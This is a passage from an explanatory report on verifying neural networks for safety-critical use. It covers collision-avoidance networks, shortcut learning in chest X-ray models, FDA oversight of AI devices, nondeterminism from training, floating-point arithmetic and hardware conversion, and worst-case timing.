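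A network that agrees with the table also reproduces any errors in it. Besides checking agreement, Damour and colleagues built simulation tests to compare how the hybrid and the original table behave in whole encounters. They argue that this additional assurance may be needed because the networks are opaque.

Christensen and colleagues extended the approach in 2026, using simplified open-source versions of the turn system and the climb-and-descend system. They checked the networks at every grid point, about 2.2 million for turns and 36 million for climbs and descents. On average, the networks gave the right advisory at 99.65 per cent of the points for turns and 97.77 per cent for climbs and descents, and a stored table covers the rest.

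| System | Networks | Stored table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns (40 networks) | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbs and descents (9 networks) | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit into the 512 megabytes of a current flight computer. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, because testing networks on familiar examples shows little about how they handle new ones. It is acceptable here because the grid contains every case the networks will ever receive, but no such grid exists for SMIRK's camera images. The combined system would be just as correct with a poorly trained network, though it would need a larger stored table.

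The two hybrids give different guarantees. Damour and colleagues proved agreement throughout each box, including between grid points. Christensen and colleagues proved it only at the grid points, and their system rounds every real state to the nearest grid point before looking up an answer. The original table instead blends the values of neighbouring points, so their system and the table can still differ between grid points. The 2026 paper leaves a proof for those regions to future work.

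The simplified versions are also much smaller than the real systems. The turn version fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and each of its networks covers 53,792 points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the corresponding part of a full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, so they present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not as a forecast. On a desktop workstation, they measured an average of less than 60 millionths of a second per advisory. ACAS X needs one advisory per second, which leaves a wide margin for a slower aircraft computer.

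## Chest X-ray networks that learned to recognise the hospital

The ACAS Xu researchers could compare their networks with a table that held an answer for every case. Developers of chest X-ray networks have only a collection of past images, each labelled with a diagnosis. They usually measure accuracy on images set aside from the same collection, and a network can score well on those images for reasons that have little to do with disease.

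### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose two hospitals supply the training images, and one treats far more pneumonia patients than the other. Technicians at both hospitals place a small metal letter in the corner of each image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the hospitals use different styles of letter.

The training algorithm adjusts the weights in whatever way brings the network's pneumonia scores closer to the labels. Most of the pneumonia images contain the first hospital's letter, so the algorithm makes the network raise the score when that letter appears, just as it does for a cloudy patch in the lung. It has no information that the patch is a sign of the disease and the letter is linked to it only by circumstance. The letter may even influence the score more than the patch does, because it always looks the same, whereas pneumonia varies from patient to patient.

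Statisticians call such a link a spurious correlation, and machine-learning researchers call a network's reliance on it shortcut learning.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens with real images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia.

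| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, using 70 per cent of the patients for training, 10 per cent to decide when to stop training and 20 per cent for testing. They used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

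| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score is higher because it also compares patients from different hospitals. Roughly 92 per cent of the ill patients in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the healthy ones came from NIH. A program that gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score would correctly rank about 73 per cent of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient (0.92 × 0.80). In another 25 per cent, both patients come from the same hospital and tie, which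 counts as half. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

Most of the fall from 0.931 on the pooled images to 0.815 in Indiana reflects an inflated pooled score, because the network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai alone, and better than at NIH alone. The false alarms show the same pattern. With the threshold set to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases in each test, the network wrongly flagged 29 per cent of healthy patients in the pooled images, 55 per cent at Mount Sinai, and 77 per cent at both NIH and Indiana. A buyer who saw only the pooled result would have expected far fewer false alarms than any of the three hospitals would get.

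To test the cause directly, Zech and colleagues built five training groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every group, and only the share of cases from each hospital differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
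| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis, and the network scored nearly the same on their images as on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. The more the pneumonia rates differed, the higher it scored on the training hospitals' pooled images. Its score in Indiana seems to have fallen from 0.732 to 0.641, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

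Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty, so masking the metal letters would not have solved the problem. The researchers suspect that the network used subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

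The risk remains even when a network is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1 per cent against 32.8 per cent in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

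### A detector that partly reads the hospital

An example with invented numbers shows how a shortcut can help on average and still be dangerous. Suppose half of ill patients have a clear shadow on the lung, 40 per cent have a faint one and 10 per cent have none. Among healthy patients, 20 per cent have a faint shadow and the rest have none. At hospital A, 500 in 1,000 patients are ill, and at hospital B, 20 in 1,000 are.

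The detector classifies an X-ray with a clear shadow as diseased and one with a clean lung as healthy. When the shadow is faint, it uses the metal letter, reporting disease if the letter is the kind used at hospital A and no disease if it is the kind used at hospital B. Hospital C later buys the detector. Half of C's patients are ill, as in A, but C uses the same letters as B.

| Hospital | Ill patients | Ill patients found | False alarms | Correct answers |
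|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 | 100 | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0 | 990 of 1,000 (99%) |
| A and B pooled | 520 | 460 | 100 | 1,840 of 2,000 (92%) |
| C | 500 | 250 | 0 | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

Without the letter, the best fixed rule for hospitals A and B is to call every faint shadow healthy, which gives 87 per cent correct answers. Using the letter raises this to 92 per cent, so training favours a detector that uses it. At hospital C, that detector misses half of the ill patients.

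A test set held out from hospitals A and B gives 92 per cent again, because the letter and the disease are linked in the test images exactly as they were in the training images. Adding more images from the same hospitals only makes that figure more precise. A held-out set is good at catching overfitting, in which a network memorises details that appear only in individual training images, but it misses the network's reliance on the letter because the link between letter and disease recurs in new images from A and B.

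Even without outside data, the table also shows that the detector finds only 10 of the 20 ill patients at B. This warning sign cannot be seen in the pooled figure of 460 out of 520.

### COVID-19 and the marks in the corner

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any feature that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a network using 408 positive images gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

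The network did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region and one research team. That network also did well on its own held-out images and badly on the other collection. Simpler models had the same gap, and so did the original network when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

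DeGrave and colleagues next looked for the features responsible. Maps of the most influential image regions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking left and right or the edges of the picture. To test the effect of the letters, they swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. A letter typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between the two image sources.

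In these experiments, changing one medically irrelevant factor changed the network's diagnosis. This is stronger evidence that the network relied on such factors than a drop in accuracy, which can have many causes.

### Whether current models still do this

Both studies used a network design that was standard several years ago, but later research suggests that newer designs still have the problem. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits real chest X-rays so that researchers can see how a diagnostic network responds. The results indicate that state-of-the-art networks trained on many diagnoses at once may use shortcuts. The paper proposes that these shortcuts come from the patients rather than the hospital, because a network can use signs of one condition to report another that often occurs with it.

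Many recent models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) says this can make the problem worse, because an image and its report may share peculiarities of the place they came from. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), a study of shortcuts in one such model, cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of collection. The comparison attributed this more to the data than to the design, which fits the failure of DeGrave's simpler models. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which compares ways of reducing shortcuts, also treats them as a continuing problem.

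These findings come from research models, so they don't show how many devices on sale have the fault, and there is little evidence on those devices. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study of 1,357 devices authorised in the United States. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

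### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

Testing at outside hospitals, known as external validation, can expose a shortcut if its link to the disease is weaker or absent there. Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead. It may then score well everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to the disease at both the original and the new hospitals, a network that relies on it can still pass the external test.

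Scoring subgroups separately, such as patients with and without a drain, can expose such cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends this in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It lists subgroups based on the hospital that supplied the data and the equipment that took the image, as well as age, sex and race. The method works only for subgroups that someone has thought to check and that contain enough patients.

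Researchers can use altered images, such as those with swapped letters, to test what a network responds to without any new patients. They can also check a collection for shortcuts before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one particular difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful data collection evidently helps, though the method would miss any shortcut it wasn't designed to detect.

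All these checks use stored images, whereas a silent trial tests the network in real time. The network runs on the hospital's own computers and analyses each new patient's X-ray, but staff treat patients as usual without seeing its output. Researchers later compare the output with the confirmed diagnoses. Because the trial includes the local scanners, patients and image archive, it can catch problems such as images with black and white reversed before they affect care.

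The main limit of a silent trial is the number of cases it can collect. A hospital with Indiana's pneumonia rate that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need more than five weeks to collect 39 cases. With 39 cases, the confidence interval for the AUC in Zech's study was 0.745 to 0.885. A silent trial also cannot show how doctors react to the output. The FDA assesses that through reader studies, which compare doctors working with and without the device.

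Monitoring after release is necessary because conditions in a hospital change, and a test before release cannot include patients who fall ill later. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports a test of an existing network on a larger and more recent set of images. The network's AUC fell from 0.73–0.78 to 0.65–0.67, depending on how the researchers prepared the images. They considered vaccination, disease severity and the patients' age and sex as possible reasons.

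### Human readers and conventional risk scores

Doctors and older statistical tools also perform differently from one hospital to the next, partly because pneumonia rates differ. Suppose a radiologist detects 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy patients at both hospitals. At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2 per cent, 82 per cent of the radiologist's positive reports would be right. At Indiana, where the rate is 1.0 per cent, only 8 per cent would be.

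*Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* notes that human readers also agree poorly with each other on some findings in children's X-rays, even after rigorous standardised training. The network in that study performed about as well as human readers, and its AUC was 5 to 11 per cent higher on outside images than on its own test images. The researchers traced this to the outside labels, on which more of the readers had agreed. A difference in performance between two hospitals may therefore partly reflect differences between the people who labelled the images. Zech and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, since radiologists differ in how readily they mention pneumonia as a possibility. This is evidence that readers disagree, not that a given radiologist gets worse after changing hospitals.

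Conventional risk scores have a related weakness. A typical score starts from a base value that reflects the disease rate where its developers collected their data, then adds points for factors such as age. In a hospital with a much lower rate, the score overstates everyone's risk. Simple statistical models can also rely on shortcuts. One of the simpler models that failed to generalise in DeGrave's study was a logistic regression, the method behind many risk scores, although its inputs were image features extracted by a neural network.

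Diagnostic tools needed checking at each new hospital before deep learning, and the FDA accepts that uneven performance across groups is not unique to it. But with deep learning, the cause is harder to find and correct. A statistician can read the base value of a risk score and lower it. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with fewer pneumonia patients knows about the move and can adjust for it. In Zech's networks, the clues to the hospital were spread over most of the image and some 7 million weights. The FDA considers AI devices "particularly susceptible to unexpected differences in performance" because they rely on relationships learned from large amounts of data and are relatively opaque to their users.

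### How the FDA treats updates and monitoring

A manufacturer that discovers a shortcut will usually want to retrain the network, but a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. The FDA now lets manufacturers get approval for planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan, and then make those changes without a further application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

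The current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan must describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The December 2024 version recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, a precaution that a held-out test set lacks.

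One of its examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the network to detect more misplaced tubes and extend it to additional X-ray machines, as long as the network passes the agreed tests. Training it to detect collapsed lungs as well would require a new application, even if the new function is just as accurate. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally.

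The rules on monitoring after release are looser. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA acknowledges that testing before release may not control the risks completely, because patients, diseases and input data change. It suggests that manufacturers watch for changes in disease rates, patient groups, images and users' behaviour, and plan how to correct a decline in performance. But it generally does not require such a plan for devices cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one. It may require a plan for a new type of device, and may make monitoring a condition of approval for devices that need full premarket approval.

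Manufacturers must in any case report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. These reports are unlikely to reveal a shortcut on their own, because a missed case of pneumonia looks like an ordinary diagnostic error until someone counts many of them. In October 2026 the draft was still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that completing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026 the FDA opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

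The FDA has meanwhile begun to arrange monitoring across manufacturers. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a non-profit healthcare-safety organisation, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. More than 1,600 such devices are now authorised, according to 康 (2026) in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, ECRI will test selected devices in its laboratory, and a public website will show the results. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, has also urged hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

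## One network, different answers: random training, computer arithmetic and timing

The chest X-ray networks learned their shortcuts from the data, so a second network trained on the same images would probably have learned them too. Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random unless a number called the seed fixes them. People who call neural networks non-deterministic may mean this randomness in training, variation in the finished network's arithmetic, or variation in its running time. Researchers have measured all three, with different results for each.

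### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same pretrained weights, varying only the random choices in the last training stage.

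They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the normal test does not cover. Some used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage, such as pixelation or blur. Another used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

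| Test | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on normal photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A network two standard deviations above the average would get about 25 per cent of the pixelated photographs right, while one two standard deviations below would get about 15 per cent. Even networks with similar accuracy could give different answers to the same photograph. On average, two of these networks gave different answers to 16 per cent of the normal photographs and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet ones.

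D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose, for example, that a program estimates a car's speed as w₁ times the reading of one sensor plus w₂ times the reading of another, and the two sensors always agree in both the training and held-out data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give perfect results on both, so held-out tests can't distinguish between them, and the random starting point determines which pair the training arrives at. If the second sensor later fails and reads zero while the car is moving at 20 metres per second, the weights (1, 0) give an estimate of 20, (0.5, 0.5) give 10 and (0, 1) give 0.

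The same thing happened with a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference.

A manufacturer therefore has to run the stress tests on the exact network it freezes. It could train several and keep the best, but D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between networks' results on the different ImageNet stress tests, so the network that is most accurate on pixelated images may not be the most accurate on blurred ones.

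These networks date from 2020, and later work has shown that fixing the seed is not always enough. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) cites an experiment by Morin and Willetts, who trained 50 networks with the same and with different seeds. They attributed about 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy to the arithmetic of the graphics processor, the parallel chip on which most networks run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Deterministic routines can remove this variation, but they raised the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. In that study, the trained network's answers could also vary from run to run unless inference used deterministic routines.

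### Why the order of additions matters

In the earlier example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 had no effect because a 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, this format can only represent numbers that are 8 apart, so the sum rounds back to 100,000,000.

Each neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics processor splits this sum among its units, and the split determines the order in which the products are added. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. The difference is usually tiny and changes the final answer only when the two highest scores are nearly equal.

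Language models make the effect easy to see. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally choosing each at random according to its probability. Engineers can instead set the model to always choose the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment from September 2025 in which a model with this setting answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different versions of the answer. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early difference can change everything after it.

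Thinking Machines found that the answers varied because the server handled different numbers of requests together. The number rises and falls with demand, and the software divides its sums differently for large and small groups. A common explanation had been that the processor's units add their results in whatever order they finish, but the routines in a typical language model do not work this way, and the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. After engineers replaced the routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, up from 26.

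Later systems have reduced this slowdown, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still describes it as noticeable. Another remedy is to store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which makes the rounding errors smaller (Yuan et al., 2025, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

A camera-based braking system like SMIRK can process one image at a time, which removes the cause that Thinking Machines identified, changes in the number of images processed together. The larger risk for such a system comes earlier, when engineers move the network to the vehicle's computer.

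### Converting a network for another computer

Engineers convert a trained network before it runs on an embedded computer, and they usually accept the converted network if its accuracy matches the original's. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) instead compared every answer, for four image classifiers and one text classifier. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answers as the original on all 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

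Many embedded systems use 8-bit integers instead, because they need less memory and can be faster. The converter divides each set of numbers by a scale factor and rounds the results. With a scale factor of 0.1, for example, it stores 3.27 as 33, which stands for 3.3. Conversion lowered the accuracy of two of the image networks by between 2.6 and 84 percentage points, which any accuracy check would detect. For the other two, four of the six 8-bit versions kept their accuracy to within one percentage point but changed between 2.4 and 4.1 per cent of the answers.

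The corrections and new errors largely cancelled out. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed about 320 answers. It corrected 102 errors, introduced 114 new ones and replaced one wrong answer with another in the rest, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. In a typical case, the original network gave a photograph a 0.14 probability of being a golden retriever and 0.12 of being a cocker spaniel, and a converted version ranked the cocker spaniel higher.

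Converters set the scale factors using a sample of images, 256 in this study. Two versions of ResNet-50 made by the same converter from different samples classified 3.4 per cent of the images differently, so chance can change a product's output even when nobody retrains the network.

Rane also found a check that takes little computation. It uses the 200 training images on which the original network's two highest probabilities are closest, and flags a conversion if the answer for any of them changes. It flagged all 40 image conversions that changed at least 0.5 per cent of answers in the main test, and none of the exact conversions.

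Even a single converted file can behave differently on different chips. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 with fixed scale factors on several processors of the kinds found in vehicles and other embedded systems. Two processors that used the same routine for integer arithmetic agreed on all 1,000 test images. Pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965, although every pair measured had agreed on all 1,000 when running the 32-bit version. Integer sums are exact in any order, but the routines differ in how they scale and round each layer's result back to 8 bits.

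Such differences matter for cars that use two computers to check each other. Shin points out that designers often choose two different chips so that one fault cannot affect both, and different chips are likely to have different integer routines. With 4 per cent disagreement and ten images per second, the comparison would raise a false alarm every two and a half seconds on average. Two pedestrian detectors would probably disagree less often, because they do not have to choose among 1,000 categories. On Rane's text classifier, which has only two categories, the 8-bit versions with equal accuracy changed 0.3 to 2.1 per cent of answers.

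Other measurements show that 8-bit arithmetic can be more consistent than 32-bit. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), a small 8-bit network gave outputs identical to the last bit on four boards with three types of processor. The 32-bit version's outputs changed on all 1,000 images when the researchers switched to another software library. In *MLVC* (2026), by contrast, no two graphics or neural processors gave identical outputs for a simple test model. A developer therefore cannot tell from the number format alone whether outputs will match, and has to compare them on the actual chips.

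The clearest argument for testing on the target hardware is that a network can fail there without any error message. Shin ran an 8-bit network on a Qualcomm processor, which ignored the network's scale factors. The network's accuracy was 75 per cent on an office computer but 0.5 per cent on the chip. This failure could only be found by testing on the chip, where almost any test would have revealed it.

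Rebuilding the software can also change how a network behaves. Compilers for neural networks search for the fastest way to run each layer on a given chip, and can choose differently each time. In *Demystifying TensorRT*, Shafi, Rai and colleagues used Nvidia's compiler to build each network three times on each of two embedded boards. Different builds gave different answers for some images, and the running time changed with every build. In a follow-up, *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, Shafi, Pandit and colleagues found that two open-source compilers were not deterministic either.

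Manufacturers can avoid this by building the program once, testing it and installing that exact file everywhere. But even if the file always gives the same answer to the same input, that answer may differ from the one given by the network the developers tested before conversion. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) makes this point about repeatability in general.

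### Rounding errors that defeat a proof

Rounding also affects mathematical proofs that small changes to an image cannot alter a network's answer. Most programs that produce such proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds every step. The collision search for ACAS Xu avoided this mismatch by running the networks themselves on every rounded input.

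Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that the running network got wrong even though a proof covered them. They first adjusted the brightness of a test image until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verification program to find the altered image that came closest to changing the network's answer. Finally, they added random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range to that image until rounding errors changed the answer.

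They tried this on 32 images from each of two collections, using five ways of computing the same network on ordinary and graphics processors. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once for every combination of collection and method. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported violations for unaltered natural test images.

Such failures are unlikely to happen by accident, since they need an image at the very edge of what the proof covers and a carefully chosen change. They matter more if an attacker can choose the input. They also weaken a proof's main advantage over a test, which is that it rules out every exception. Jia and Rinard warn that proving a slightly stronger property than necessary is not guaranteed to prevent these failures. They recommend either making the proof account for the arithmetic of the software in use or designing the network with number steps so coarse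 that rounding errors disappear. A proof that accounts for the software's arithmetic stops being valid if the manufacturer later switches to a faster routine or a chip with lower precision.

### Correct answers that arrive too late

Biondi, Nesti and colleagues write in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* that a control output that comes too late, such as a car's braking command, "could be useless or even dangerous". By the braking formula used earlier for SMIRK, a car at 70 km/h on a dry road stops in about 29.5 metres, just short of a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. If the detection comes a tenth of a second late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h.

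Engineers therefore need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on given hardware for any permitted input and starting condition. They can calculate an upper limit by adding the slowest time for each step along the longest path through the program, but this requires a detailed model of the processor. They can also measure many runs and add a safety margin, but those runs may not include the worst case.

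Most neural networks are in one way easier to analyse than ordinary programs, because they perform the same operations for every image and so have no rarely used path that might take much longer. The steps after the network are less regular; for instance, removing duplicate boxes around the same person can take longer in a crowded street.

The main difficulty is contention, where several programs compete for the same processor. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that a single ResNet-50 used more than 98 per cent of the graphics processor on a small embedded board. Biondi and colleagues note that most software for running networks is designed for good average speed. Delays can become long and unpredictable when several networks share a chip that cannot interrupt a calculation.

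Suppose a pedestrian detector takes 20 milliseconds and has a deadline of 50, and a network that reads road signs takes 45 milliseconds on the same chip. If a camera image arrives just after the sign reader has started, the detector waits 45 milliseconds and finishes after 65. Each network meets the deadline when engineers test it alone, so they can find the problem only by testing both together.

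Running time is also hard to predict from the amount of calculation. On one chip, Shin found that a detector with less to calculate than ResNet-50 was 26 times slower because it had to send 5.5 megabytes of output over a slow connection, compared with ResNet-50's 4 kilobytes. Converting ResNet-50 to 8 bits made it about twice as fast on two processors but at least 1.6 times slower on two others that lacked a suitable instruction. In another case, a missing software library made the network run on the ordinary processor instead of the graphics processor, again without an error message, and each image took 11.8 milliseconds instead of 0.4.

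Biondi and colleagues propose software that schedules the networks so that engineers can calculate an upper limit on the delay. A watchdog, a separate timer, detects late or missing output and switches to a simpler controller. *Uncertainty Probing and Compensation in Safety-Critical Systems*, from ILS Stuttgart, proposes using a learning algorithm to search for the inputs that take longest to process, but so far reports results only for simple artificial functions.

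Deep learning contributes to these timing problems only indirectly, because networks need so much calculation that engineers run them on chips and software designed to be fast on average. A conventional image-processing program on the same busy chip would wait just as long.

### The case for calling a frozen network deterministic

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, argue in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that randomness is not the problem. They write that the outputs of machine-learning systems are "neither random nor unpredictable" and consistently reflect the training data.

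The measurements support their point about randomness. All five original networks gave bit-identical outputs when Rane ran them a second time. Shin repeated one 8-bit experiment 30 times with identical results, and even the language model became repeatable once its software always added numbers in the same order. Most of the variation in these studies appeared when someone changed the seed, the scale factors, the build or the chip. Aviation already controls such changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator EASA expects developers to show that converting a network has not made it worse, and to analyse the effects of any later change to the platform.

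Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) calls the outcome of training "highly stochastic", but a finished network can still always give the same output for the same input. The Stuttgart researchers list non-deterministic execution as a source of uncertainty. Some routines can cause it, but engineers can detect and usually remove it.

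The claim that neural networks are unpredictable is harder to dismiss. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. This is often true, but the network misclassified Jia and Rinard's altered images, which were almost identical to images it classified correctly. Consistent responses to inputs like the training data are also little evidence of how a model will respond to other inputs. On pixelated photographs, for example, equally accurate networks scored anywhere from about 15 to 25 per cent. Bezzecchi and colleagues count unusual cases and data from outside the training distribution among the unsolved difficulties.

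### Which tests repeatability makes unnecessary

Engineers need to run the same image through a frozen network only a few times on the target computer to confirm that no routine adds numbers in a different order from run to run. After a software update, they can compare the network's new answers with the stored ones for each image.

Engineers need to test a network on just as many different images even if it always gives the same output for the same image. Suppose such a network is a detector that gets one image in 1,000 wrong. If engineers run it 1,000 times on one image, they see either no errors or 1,000, and learn no more than from a single run. If they run it once on each of 1,000 independently chosen images, they have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one error.

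How much of the earlier evidence remains valid depends on what has changed since the last test.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| None | None, though new inputs still need testing |
| Another program added to the same chip | Timing with all programs running |
| Network rebuilt, converted or moved to another chip | Answers to stored images, compared one by one, and timing |
| Network retrained, even on the same data | All tests, including stress tests |

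Comparing the network's answers on stored images takes little time and needs the target computer, but no road or flight trials. Only the timing tests require the complete system under realistic load, and conventional software on the same chip would need them too.

Repeatability has one disadvantage for a manufacturer with thousands of identical cars on the road. If the frozen network gets an image wrong in one car, it will get the same image wrong in all of them until someone finds the error and replaces the network.

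## Estimating failure rates: driverless-car mileage and a railway obstacle detector

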